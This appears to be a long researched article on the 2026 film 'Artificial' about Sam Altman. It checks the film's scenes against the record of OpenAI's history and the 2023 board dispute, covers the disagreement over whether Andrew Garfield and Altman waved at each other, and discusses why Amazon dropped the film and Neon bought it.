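The opening scene, in which the young Sutskever barges in on Hinton, is close to a story Hinton himself tells. In a 2024 interview, he remembered an urgent knock at his office door. Sutskever said he had been cooking fries over the summer and would rather work in Hinton's lab. Hinton suggested making an appointment, and Sutskever proposed talking right away. Hinton gave him a paper on backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors. About a week later, Sutskever came back and asked why Hinton didn't combine backpropagation with a better optimisation technique, an idea that had taken Hinton and his colleagues years to reach.

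In the film, Hinton turns the young Sutskever away, and Sutskever returns at once to correct him at the board. Rich has compressed a week into a few minutes and made Hinton less welcoming. He probably invented Sutskever's habit of wiping other people's calculations off the board, but the quick and tactless objection comes from the record.

The sale to Google is also real. ScreenAnarchy's critic says that Hinton and Sutskever sell their startup for 44 million, and the journalist Cade Metz gives the price as $44 million in *Genius Makers* (2021), his history of the field. But the company had a third owner, Alex Krizhevsky, the student who wrote much of the code for the image-recognition system that made it valuable. Reviewers mention only two sellers. If the film leaves out Krizhevsky, it makes Sutskever look more like a lone genius than he was.

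The Google meeting of November 2014 is harder to believe. Sutskever says that artificial general intelligence may be 30 or 40 years away, and Hinton insists it is at least a century away. The real Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, which is roughly the estimate the film gives Sutskever. The dialogue is probably invented, and it exaggerates how much the two men disagreed.

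### Musk as a sceptic

In the film, Musk joins Altman in courting Sutskever, but The A.V. Club's critic describes him as sceptical. It is well established that both men helped recruit Sutskever, but how much credit each deserves is disputed. Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he had been instrumental in hiring OpenAI's key scientists, Sutskever above all, and that he had won Sutskever back after Google's side talked him out of leaving. Critics describe Altman as doing most of the courting in the film.

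Musk's scepticism seems to come too early. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI published in March 2024 in response to his lawsuit, he told the other founders that announcing $100 million in funding would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. The offer suggests he wasn't yet sceptical, though he eventually gave only $38 million.

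Musk's documented doubts come from later. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Rich may have moved this attitude back to 2015, or may just have wanted a foil for Altman's enthusiasm. The running joke about Musk's impatience is better supported, since both emails show that he thought everyone else was moving too slowly and spending too little.

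### The chant and the bunker

The chants of "Feel the AGI!" are the clearest case of the film giving one man's behaviour to another. Adams describes Altman leading them, but Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Sutskever led employees in that chant at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. It was his catchphrase, and staff made a Slack emoji of it. Hao and Warzel also reported that at a company retreat he set fire to a wooden effigy representing an AI that had turned against human interests.

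In the film, Altman creates the cult and Sutskever is too innocent to notice it. According to The Atlantic, Sutskever himself behaved something like a spiritual leader at OpenAI. The change matters more than a wrong date would, because his fervour made him more complicated than the film's earnest scientist and makes his later fear of the technology easier to understand.

The trailer's joke that Altman is "not a scientist" is fairer. Strange thinks the joke is aimed at people who take Altman for an AI engineer, and compares Altman to Steve Jobs, who presented products that Steve Wozniak and others had engineered. Altman studied computer science at Stanford but dropped out after two years and made his name as a founder and investor. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.

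If Altman is right, the armed basement in the teaser is made up, though his survivalist preparations are documented. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," he told Vanity Fair, as Stern (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*. He did admit to a "survivalist mindset" and said that his ranch can run off-grid. In 2016, he told Tad Friend of The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and some land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

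In *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, Semafor's technology editor Albergotti (2026) objected to this sort of embellishment. He thought that turning a great startup story into a Bond film without James Bond made it less interesting than reality. He pointed out that the teaser came out on the day OpenAI became the first AI company to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Albergotti was judging a teaser, and the finished film feels much less like a supervillain's lair. Still, his complaint applies to the bunker, because Altman's real list of supplies is odder and more revealing than a wall of machine guns.

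### The board's reasons

The film presents the firing as the result of what Reuters calls the "ethical differences and conflict over AI safety" between Altman and Sutskever. The evidence supports only part of this explanation.

The directors complained mainly that they couldn't trust Altman. Safety was part of the complaint because some of his alleged lies concerned OpenAI's safety procedures. Sutskever told a director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. He seems to have distrusted Altman as a person, and to have worried about that more because he thought the technology made the stakes unusually high. A film that makes safety the main issue therefore simplifies his motives but doesn't invent them.

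The trailer's Candy Crush scene also changes the accusation against Altman from deceit to negligence. Toner accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety, but in the trailer he is barely listening. The phone game is probably a comic invention.

The film seems kindest in its treatment of Sutskever's own conduct. The A.V. Club's critic describes a man too earnest to lie, but Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had hidden his memo from Altman. This was not necessarily dishonest, and he had a plausible reason for secrecy, but it took patience and calculation, which are hard to reconcile with a hero who has no guile. Rich may not have known this, since the testimony came out after he had written the script.

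The film also simplifies Murati. Critics describe her character as a voice of caution, but by November 2023 the real Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. She then took Altman's job, and within two days she was pressing for his return.

### Zeke and the film's simpler world

Zeke, the shaggy doomsayer played by Jason Schwartzman, is the character most likely to be invented. Kornits introduced him only as "whoever Zeke is", and nobody of that name had a prominent part in the events of 2023. He could be a composite of several AI safety researchers, a disguised version of one, or pure invention. In the trailer he warns of disaster, so he may be there to voice what many people were writing in papers and blog posts.

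Composite characters are common in films like this, and they rarely do much harm when the audience can tell. ScreenAnarchy's critic complained more broadly that the whole film takes place in a simplified reality where the moral questions are more black and white than they were. The shifts described above support her, since the chant, Hinton's century and Sutskever's guilelessness all make the contrast between the idealist and the salesman clearer than it was. The A.V. Club's critic thought the film was trying to "correct the record" about Altman. It can do that only in part, because it corrects Altman's public image by simplifying Sutskever's.

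### How the people portrayed have answered

Altman has responded with good humour. "He did walk like me," he told Vanity Fair, and he was struck by how well Garfield had caught his mannerisms. He said he didn't expect an "accurate depiction", "except for the walk", because he thought the filmmakers were "trying to make a good movie and maybe it will be good" rather than aiming for accuracy. The interview was published by 5 October, the day of the premiere, when Altman had seen only the September teaser, the only trailer then available. He therefore could not respond to the film's treatment of the firing or of his friendship with Sutskever. The bunker scene is the only one he is reported to have contradicted.

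OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. Garfield said he had "a lot of compassion" for a man nearly his own age who has to watch someone make a film about him. He also defended the scrutiny, saying the public needs to know who is in power.

Musk appears to have said nothing in public about "Artificial", though he is usually outspoken about films. In September, about a month before Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk* opened in cinemas, he wrote that "dogshit deserves more respect" and circulated insulting pictures of the director, according to The A.V. Club's *No one put in the newspaper that Elon is mad* (2026). His role in "Artificial" is smaller, and he may not mind the rest of the film because he has told courts for more than two years that Altman is untrustworthy, and the film largely portrays Altman that way. It is unclear whether Sutskever, Murati or Brockman has commented.

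### Whether Altman is dishonest

The portrayal depends more on Altman's honesty than on any single scene. The most extensive journalistic case against him is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow said he had worked on it for a year and a half. He and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed internal memos that had never been made public, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

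Their article opens with Sutskever's secret messages to the three independent directors. He had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. He later described 52 pages under oath, and the larger figure may include his memo about Brockman. A list of Altman's alleged habits began with the word "Lying". Toner and McCauley took the material as confirmation of concerns they already had, and Sutskever gave them the evidence and the vote they needed.

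Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had also kept notes, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's judgement that the documents amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to want Altman discredited. But they wrote these documents while they worked with him, so commercial rivalry can't explain what is in them, though office politics might.

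The New Yorker article also shows that the break was personal. Sutskever had once considered both Altman and Brockman friends, and in 2019 he officiated at Brockman's wedding, held in OpenAI's offices with a robotic hand as ring bearer. The friendship at the centre of the film therefore has a real basis, but the wedding suggests that Sutskever was at least as close to Brockman, whom critics hardly mention, as he was to Altman.

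Altman rejects the charge. At the trial in May 2026 he described himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to an Associated Press headline carried by Fortune. Musk's lawyers called him a liar in their closing argument. The jurors didn't have to choose between these descriptions, because they found that Musk had sued too late.

Altman's defenders include Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his managers. In response to Toner's complaint that the board hadn't been told about the release of ChatGPT, they wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman might therefore have thought the launch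 too minor to report, but that doesn't contradict Toner's claim that he didn't report it. Taylor and Summers were also defending a chief executive whose return they had been appointed to oversee, and six months of good behaviour under close watch is weak evidence of how he behaved in the years before.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has defended Altman on a more specific point. Sutskever's memo repeated a story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar conduct. Graham said in May 2024 that nobody had fired Altman. He said that he and his colleagues had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. If Graham is right, at least one accusation in the memo was wrong or badly distorted.

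There is strong evidence that several people who worked closely with Altman stopped believing him, separately and at different times. The evidence that he told particular lies is weaker, and often rests on second-hand accounts or one person's memory of a conversation. Garfield's Altman, who flatters people to their faces and betrays them behind their backs, is a fair dramatisation of what his accusers say. But the film's audience sees him do it, while the board members who fired him mostly had to rely on what other people told them.

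## Whether Garfield and Altman waved at each other

A minor dispute about Altman's truthfulness began in the week of the New York premiere. Altman says he came across Garfield filming outside Altman's house in San Francisco and that they waved at each other. Garfield says he has never seen Altman in person. Altman probably waved and Garfield didn't notice, but neither man has offered any proof.

### The statements from August to November 2026

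Garfield had told at least three interviewers that he and Altman had never met before anyone asked him about a wave. He said so in an Esquire interview, which The Playlist's *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In 'Artificial'* (2026) covered on 26 August. The same month he told Variety that he had no phone number or email address for Altman and "still would love to meet Sam", as *Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial* reports. In September he said again on the SmartLess podcast that they had never met, according to PinkNews.

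Garfield therefore didn't invent his denial in response to Altman. But his early remarks are weak evidence about whether the two waved at each other, since few people would claim to have met someone they had only waved at in the street.

Altman told his story in his October interview with Vanity Fair. AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026) quotes it at length. He had ignored notices on his street about filming, and one morning he walked out to get coffee and found cameras and "a guy dressed exactly like me with my same backpack". The man walked so much like him that he felt he was in a glitch in a simulation, until he realised what was going on. "We waved and went on," he said. Stern reported that Altman had never spoken to Garfield. "I waved at him that one time and that was it," Altman told the magazine.

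At a question-and-answer session after the premiere on 5 October, Garfield replied, "If that happened, I must have blacked out" (Stern, 2026, *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'*). He confirmed that the crew had filmed outside the house but said they hadn't seen Altman that day.

GQ published both sides in early November. *Andrew Garfield Never Waved at Sam Altman* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the longest extract from Garfield's answer. Garfield said he had replayed Altman's interview a few times because it confused him. He said someone had told the crew that Altman wasn't home, and he remembered seeing perhaps one security guard. He suggested that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me", but said he had no idea. An OpenAI representative told GQ that Altman had been home during the filming and did wave at Garfield.

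Vanity Fair returned to the subject on 19 November, the day after the full trailer came out. According to The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met*, Garfield told the magazine he had been "*really* looking out for" Altman during the shoot. He said he had looked into every tinted car window and the windows of the house, and had checked on the security guard. He hadn't seen Altman, and wished he had.

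Monica Barbaro was blunter, saying, "I question the validity of his statement about being there while we were filming." She called the story "textbook", which The A.V. Club took as a reference to Altman's reputation for deception. She also said that "we don't know if that's true", so she was expressing a suspicion rather than something she had seen. She isn't neutral either, since local press reports during the shoot described her as Garfield's girlfriend.

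### What exactly they disagree about

Garfield and Altman both say that Guadagnino's crew filmed outside Altman's house and that the two men have never spoken. They disagree about whether Altman was there and whether anyone waved.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Garfield is only repeating what someone told the crew, and doesn't claim to know where Altman was that day. If that person was one of Altman's guards, he had an obvious reason to tell strangers that Altman was out, whether or not it was true.

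Altman's account also varies on whether Garfield waved back. "We waved" means that Garfield did, but "I waved at him" and the OpenAI representative's statement mention only Altman's wave. This matters because Garfield could have missed a wave from Altman, but he could hardly have returned one without noticing.

### The day of the shoot

Reports from the time support the setting of Altman's story. KTVU's *Andrew Garfield, other celebrities, seen filming movie in SF* places Garfield outside the house on a Wednesday. SFist's *People Are Spotting That OpenAI Movie Being Shot* (2025), published on Thursday 31 July, covers sightings from the same week, so that Wednesday was almost certainly 30 July.

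A neighbour, Sam White, told KTVU that he had received a flyer about the filming, which fits the notices Altman remembers. Security kept onlookers back, but White watched from a block away for about an hour while the crew shot one scene repeatedly from different angles. Even from there, he could see how well Garfield had caught Altman's mannerisms.

The crew probably spent one day outside the house, though this is unconfirmed. Garfield speaks of a single day, and the production company told KTVU that the crew had since left the city. Italy for Movies, an Italian register of film shoots, lists only six days for all of California, and the crew used several other San Francisco locations in that time.

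Garfield's clothes are less helpful. Pinkvilla's *Andrew Garfield Turns into Sam Altman As He Films For Artificial* describes footage of him in front of the house in grey slacks and a blazer, talking on the phone. It doesn't mention a backpack, but he may have carried one in another shot, or the article may have left it out.

Other people noticed the walk too, including a bystander who posted a clip on Reddit and said in the caption that Garfield had "nailed the Sam Altman walk". This makes Altman's story only slightly more believable, because such clips had been online for more than a year when he told it, and he could have picked up the detail from them.

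Pinkvilla also quotes an onlooker who asked some of the crew whether Altman knew about the filming and was told "he does now". This is an anonymous account of a joke, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Altman's claim that he didn't know about the shoot until he walked into it.

### The possible explanations

Garfield is unlikely to have waved at Altman and forgotten, because he was looking for the man he was playing and would surely have remembered finding him.

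More plausibly, Garfield never noticed Altman's wave. An actor in the middle of a scene could miss one raised hand among onlookers a block away, and Garfield mentions checking only cars and windows. But if Altman had walked out of his front door onto the set, a crew making a film about him would probably have recognised him. This explanation is therefore most plausible if Altman saw the filming from some way off. White's experience shows that Altman could have recognised the mannerisms from that distance.

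If Altman waved at someone else, as Garfield suggests, there must have been a second man with Altman's clothes, backpack and walk. According to Donaldson, Garfield had no body double that day to replace him on camera, and no stand-in to take his place while the crew set up lights and lenses. The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield denies meeting Sam Altman during 'Artificial' filming despite CEO's claims* (2026) also reports that he denied having a body double. Donaldson suggests that Altman may just have seen "some dude in a backpack", but a random passer-by is unlikely to have had Altman's walk as well.

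Another possibility is that Altman waved at Garfield and someone near Garfield waved back. The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield and Monica Barbaro step into Silicon Valley in 'Artificial'* describes a scene from the San Francisco shoot in which a group of men flank Garfield, but doesn't identify the house as the location. No one involved has suggested this possibility, but it would explain why Altman said "we".

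The two men could be remembering different days, but only if Garfield filmed outside the house at least twice, and the reports point to a single day. If the crew returned without him, Altman must have seen someone else in costume. That is unlikely too, because Garfield denies there was a double.

The last possibility is that there was no wave, and Altman either lied or misremembered. Donaldson offers a plausible motive for lying, that Altman wanted to seem unbothered by the film. But the lie would have been reckless for such a small benefit, since a whole film crew could have contradicted him. His reputation is a reason to want his account confirmed, but it isn't evidence about what happened that morning.

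Altman was more likely mistaken than lying. Fourteen months passed between the shoot and the interview, and by then he had watched the teaser. He might have seen the filming from a window, or only in a clip, and later remembered it as an encounter. However, OpenAI repeated the claim after Garfield publicly denied it, so Altman was apparently sure of his memory.

The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that Altman waved and Garfield didn't see him. The crew's information about where Altman was would have to be wrong or out of date, and Altman would have to have used "we" loosely, but neither man would have to be lying.

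### Headlines and quotations

The most misleading headline is Landymore's (2026), *Andrew Garfield Says Sam Altman Straight Up Lied About Meeting Him*. Garfield doesn't accuse Altman of lying in any of the remarks that Landymore quotes. Landymore himself writes that "someone is clearly lying here" and bets that it is Altman, citing The New Yorker's investigation. He leaves out Garfield's suggestion of mistaken identity, which weakens the claim that someone must be lying. Barbaro came closer to accusing Altman, but she spoke almost two weeks after Landymore's article appeared.

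Donaldson considers the possibility of a mistake, but thinks it would make Altman look just as foolish as a lie would. Her article is openly hostile to him, and its headline presents Garfield's denial as fact.

The word "meeting" caused a different confusion. Altman claimed only a wave, but Stern wrote on 5 October that he had come "face-to-face" with Garfield. A month later, The Express Tribune and others reported that Garfield denied a meeting, though Altman had never described one. The quotation in Italiano's (2026) headline, *'I Wasn't There': Andrew Garfield Straight Up Denies Ever Meeting Sam Altman*, is particularly confusing. Out of context, it suggests that Garfield wasn't at the shoot, but he says he was. He presumably meant that he wasn't part of any such encounter.

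*Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026) also used the word "disputes" but was fairer, putting the suggestion of mistaken identity directly under the headline. The A.V. Club also asked in its headline whether the men had met, but its subheading correctly described a disagreement about waving.

### Evidence that could settle it

The production's call sheets, which are the crew's daily schedules, would show how often Garfield worked outside the house and whether anyone who could be mistaken for him was there. Call sheets normally list each day's locations, working hours and performers, including any stand-ins.

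The notices on Altman's street could also help establish the dates. Film SF's *Filming Notice* (2026), the San Francisco film office's standard form, has spaces for the location, date, and start and finish times. That version dates from April 2026, but the flyers White and his neighbours received in 2025 probably gave similar details. Altman's calendar or phone records might then show whether he was at home, and the guard Garfield remembers could say who told the crew he was out.

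Only video could show the wave. The crew filmed the scene several times from different angles, so unused footage may include the people watching. Bystanders also made recordings, and security cameras at the house may have covered the street. A clip of Altman waving would confirm his claim that he waved and show whether Garfield waved back. Footage without a wave would be weaker evidence, since Altman could have been out of the frame or passed by between takes. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have released any such evidence.

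## How the film was made, dropped by Amazon and bought by Neon

Guadagnino filmed outside Altman's house in the first week of the shoot, which Amazon MGM Studios was financing. Less than a year later, the studio gave up the nearly finished film. In the meantime, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. That investment probably contributed to the withdrawal, but nobody involved has said so on the record, and the evidence for a link is circumstantial. Neon bought the film within two weeks of the studio's withdrawal.

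### From script to shoot

Rich's script went around Hollywood for months before Amazon took it. *'Artificial': Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio* (Ruimy, 2025) relayed a report by the news company Puck that Warner Bros. and Paramount had turned it down and that some executives had called it "dull". Ruimy thought Rich's reputation for slight, stylised comedy might explain their hesitation. Courtenay Valenti, Amazon MGM's film chief, championed the project. David Heyman, who produced the Harry Potter films, was already attached.

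Rich was at Harvard with Mark Zuckerberg and swore off social media after his roommate became one of Facebook's first dozen users, according to TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*.

The trade press reported in early June 2025 that Guadagnino was likely to direct. Morris (2025) wrote on 9 June, in *Amazon's MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman*, that Amazon was hurrying to start filming that summer, although it hadn't formally approved the film or signed any actors. Garfield officially joined in mid-July, and rehearsals in Italy were due to start that week. Hoffman, Schwartzman and Barinholtz also joined in July. Rylance joined in September, more than a month after filming began.

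It is unclear why the production moved so fast. TheWrap lists a war film about the DC Comics soldier Sgt. Rock as the most recent of Guadagnino's many unmade projects, so he may have had a gap in his schedule. He also tends to work quickly. Amazon released his previous film, *After the Hunt*, in October 2025, the same month he finished shooting "Artificial".

Filming started in San Francisco's Dolores Park on 30 July 2025 and moved to Turin after a few days, so Guadagnino presumably shot most of this Californian story in northern Italy. In an interview reproduced in *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops 'Artificial'*, he described silent self-driving cars passing homeless people and drug users in San Francisco, and called this "the perfect image to illustrate the theme".

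Neon (2026) lists Rich, Guadagnino, Heyman, Jeffrey Clifford and Jennifer Fox as producers. Marco Costa, who often works with Guadagnino, edited the film, and Damon Albarn of the bands Blur and Gorillaz wrote the score and original songs. Most reports put the budget at $40 million. The New York Times reported that Amazon had spent about that much by June 2026, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

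### Amazon's early support

Amazon knew what kind of film it was making. Siegler writes in *Amazon Meddles* that its executives read successive versions of the screenplay and watched cuts as the work progressed. He also quotes Variety's report that Amazon had seen all the early drafts before Guadagnino joined. Gadget Review's *Amazon Made a Film About Sam Altman and ChatGPT* quotes Puck's Matt Belloni, who found it "surprising and applause-worthy that Amazon would make this movie".

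At one point the studio thought "Artificial" could bring Guadagnino back to the Academy Awards, where *Call Me by Your Name* had earned four nominations. It tested the film in four markets, and Variety understood that several of the screenings had gone very well.

Amazon may have been losing interest in the film before dropping it. The studio had planned a 2026 release, but Dark Horizons' *Amazon Dumps Guadagnino's OpenAI Film* reports that it delayed the film to 2027 a few weeks before dropping it. AceShowbiz mentions a possible premiere at South by Southwest, a Texas festival held in March. The delay took the film out of the 2026 awards race. But it may have been ordinary scheduling, since it would also have put more time between "Artificial" and *The Social Reckoning*, which Sony was releasing in October.

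### The Amazon and OpenAI deal

When Amazon took on the film, its main investment in an AI company was in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Morris expected viewers to search the film for corporate bias, which at that time would have meant bias against OpenAI. Siegler doesn't claim that Amazon commissioned the film to help Anthropic, but says it couldn't have hurt.

Amazon's financial interest in OpenAI grew after the shoot. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement to use Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Amazon announced a much larger partnership. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion would follow "in the coming months" if certain conditions were met.

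The announcements don't state the conditions. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* (2026), relaying GeekWire's reading of regulatory filings, says the first payment was due by 31 March 2026 and the deadline for the rest is the end of 2028. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon had paid any of the $35 billion by the time it dropped the film.

OpenAI also agreed to expand its cloud contract with Amazon Web Services by $100 billion over eight years and to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon Web Services became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for building and managing AI agents. The two companies planned to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products.

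Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). SoftBank and Nvidia contributed $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in a television interview that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners", and Amazon quoted the interview in its explanation of the deal.

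Amazon announced on 19 June that it was dropping the film, exactly 16 weeks after the companies announced their partnership. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino's Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* correctly put the gap at about four months. Some accounts wrongly put it at only days, including The News International's *Lucas Guadagnino breaks silence on Amazon axing his AI movie* (2026), which gives it as "just a few days". The confusion may have come from the subheading of TheWrap's later analysis, which describes the deal as "just closed", although the article itself dates the investment to four months earlier.

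### Two weeks in June

Guadagnino learned on Tuesday 16 June that Amazon was dropping the film, according to The A.V. Club's *Amazon abruptly drops Luca Guadagnino's movie about new "strategic partner" Sam Altman*. Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, reportedly made the decision and told him. By Thursday other studios were already watching the film. Puck broke the story late that night, according to the trade publication Screen Daily.

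In a statement on Friday, an Amazon spokesperson expressed "the utmost respect and admiration" for Guadagnino and said "Artificial" would be "better served if it were released by a different studio". The company promised to help the filmmakers find one, but didn't explain why another studio would serve the film better.

CAA Media Finance, the film-sales arm of Creative Artists Agency, ran the search for a buyer. Netflix and Focus Features soon declined. Variety reported in *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman Movie After Amazon* that A24 and Clockwork, a Warner Bros. label, had also declined by Sunday 21 June. Warner Bros. had now turned the project down twice, first as a script and then as a nearly finished film. Mubi, a streaming service and distributor that had handled Guadagnino's work before, became the favourite, and Neon was also in contention.

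Guadagnino first commented publicly on Friday 26 June, on the Italian talk show *Otto e mezzo*. When the host, Lilli Gruber, asked why people saw the film as dangerous, he replied that he couldn't say much "because we are right in the middle of this situation". But he did say that such "industrial policies" were "certainly not new", as *Guadagnino's OpenAI Film 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon* (2026) reports. That article, by the Indian news agency ANI, concludes that Amazon's decision hadn't surprised him. But his remark doesn't contradict the New York Times report that the decision "shocked the filmmakers", because he could have known that companies do such things without expecting Amazon to do it to him.

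Neon announced on Tuesday 30 June that it had bought the film's worldwide rights from Amazon MGM Studios. The sale followed a bidding process, according to AP's *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. Alison Cohen negotiated the deal on Neon's behalf with CAA Media Finance and Amazon MGM.

Neon's announcement doesn't give a price. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"*, citing Puck, says Neon offered more than $20 million. Mubi had lowered its bid after the other studios passed. The same report calls this Neon's most expensive acquisition, ahead of *Ferrari* and *Together*, which cost it $15 million each. If the figure is right, Amazon recovered roughly half of what it spent. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon will also receive a share of the film's earnings.

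Neon immediately said that "Artificial" would compete in that year's Oscar race. TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Movie 'Artificial'* noted that Neon's autumn schedule was already crowded and guessed that the film might take the Christmas Day slot of Chloe Domont's *A Place in Hell*. Neon did choose Christmas Day for the limited release. A Venice premiere was under discussion in June, but the film opened in New York.

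### Was the film too dark?

Belloni's account in Puck comes closest to explaining Amazon's thinking. An anonymous source "familiar with Amazon's rationale" told him that the finished film was markedly darker than Rich's script and Guadagnino's pitch. According to Belloni, Hopkins watched a cut and decided to drop the film.

The source may be right about the tone. Rich is a comic writer, and the script Ruimy described in July 2025 had Musk worrying more about his malfunctioning driverless Tesla than about AI getting out of control. A director can film scenes more grimly than the writer imagined them, and music and editing can change the tone further.

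However, the script was already hostile to Altman. Schwartz (2026), in *Why Amazon Ditched Its Prestige Sam Altman Biopic*, quotes Belloni, who had read the script and called it a "drive-by hit on Altman" that depicted him as "a liar and a master schemer". Amazon's executives had read it too, so they could have been surprised by how bleak the film felt, but hardly by its negative portrayal of Altman.

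A second anonymous source, an insider who had seen the film, told Variety that audiences would like Altman and Musk least. That suggests the portrayal was unsympathetic, but it doesn't show that Amazon objected to it. Siegler doubts that Amazon cared much about offending Musk, a long-standing rival of its founder, Jeff Bezos.

Amazon told reporters that its decision to drop the film had nothing to do with the subject matter or the depiction of Altman, according to AceShowbiz, which cites TheWrap. This denial is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Belloni's source. If Hopkins withdrew because the film was too dark, its treatment of its main characters was probably part of the reason.

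### Commercial doubts

A studio can also drop a film because it expects to lose money. A top agent who had read the script told TheWrap it was "a big 'who cares' slog", and executives had called it dull a year earlier. Critics had derided Guadagnino's *After the Hunt*, as World of Reel noted. Amazon MGM had a hit in 2026 with *Project Hail Mary*, but its releases *Mercy*, *Crime 101* and *Masters of the Universe* did not earn back their budgets, according to TheWrap.

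By June Amazon had already spent the $40 million. It could pay to market the film and hope for good ticket sales, or sell it for whatever another company would offer. If it forecast poor ticket sales, a guaranteed $20 million might have looked attractive. Four other companies turned the film down, which suggests that Amazon wasn't alone in its doubts, although they may have had other reasons, such as the price or their own relations with OpenAI.

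But commercial doubts don't easily explain why Amazon gave up the film completely. Amazon owns Prime Video, one of the world's largest streaming services, and could have put "Artificial" there after a short cinema run. Siegler compares the case to *Wolfs*, a 2024 comedy with George Clooney and Brad Pitt, which Apple still showed in a few cinemas and on its streaming service after cancelling a wide cinema release. Amazon also withdrew from "Artificial" before it knew what anyone would pay for it. Amazon isn't known to have given weak sales prospects as the reason, though this would have been less embarrassing than the explanation most people assumed.

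### Legal risk

There is very little evidence that Amazon feared a lawsuit, and no report describes a legal threat from Altman, OpenAI or Musk. Schwartz cites *The Apprentice* (2024), a film about the young Donald Trump, to show how easily studios back down under pressure. Trump's campaign sent the film's backers a cease-and-desist letter, and larger American distributors stayed away. Schwartz does not suggest that Altman made a similar threat.

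Any legal risk would also have passed to the film's buyer. Neon is much smaller than Amazon and less able to afford a long court case, yet it bought the film within days and announced a release that year. Altman would also struggle to win a defamation suit because he is a public figure. Amazon's lawyers may still have raised concerns privately, but no document or source, named or anonymous, supports this explanation.

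### The tie to OpenAI

Most commentators blamed the $50 billion investment. Schwartz argues that even a summer blockbuster would have been worth less to Amazon than its partnership with OpenAI, and that the film had become "an unsustainable source of potential public embarrassment". Siegler reaches the same conclusion by comparing a deal worth tens of billions with a film worth tens of millions. Neither claims inside knowledge. The agent who found the script boring told TheWrap it was "undoubtable" that the investment had influenced the decision, but TheWrap doesn't say how the agent would know.

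The companies' announcements show that Amazon had a strong interest in good relations with OpenAI, but they don't mention the film. The rest of the case depends on timing and on the past behaviour of Amazon and Bezos. TheWrap noted that Bezos stopped The Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and that Amazon spent $75 million on a documentary about Melania Trump. Variety noted that Altman attended Bezos's wedding in 2025. None of this shows that Bezos or Altman intervened over "Artificial". OpenAI didn't respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

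Comparing the sums also exaggerates Amazon's risk. The two companies had already signed their agreement, and there is no sign that OpenAI threatened to leave it over the film. Amazon risked losing some goodwill in a partnership meant to last for years, with joint products still in development. It also had a stake in OpenAI's planned stock-market flotation, which bad publicity about Altman could harm.

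The four-month gap is also hard to explain by the partnership alone, because Amazon could have dropped the film in February or March but kept working on it. Perhaps nobody senior enough had considered the conflict until Hopkins watched the nearly finished film. In that case, the business tie and the dark portrayal would both have contributed to the decision. A harsh film about Altman would have been tolerable while Amazon was mainly backing his rival, but awkward once it was backing him. This is an inference, but it fits the known facts better than either explanation alone.

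Guadagnino hinted at something similar on Italian television, where he compared his situation to that of *The Reagans*, a 2003 miniseries about Ronald and Nancy Reagan. The American network CBS dropped it under pressure from Republicans, and it later ran on a smaller channel. The comparison implies that someone pressured Amazon, or that Amazon feared pressure. He didn't name anyone, but the film still needed a buyer at the time, so he had good reason to be careful.

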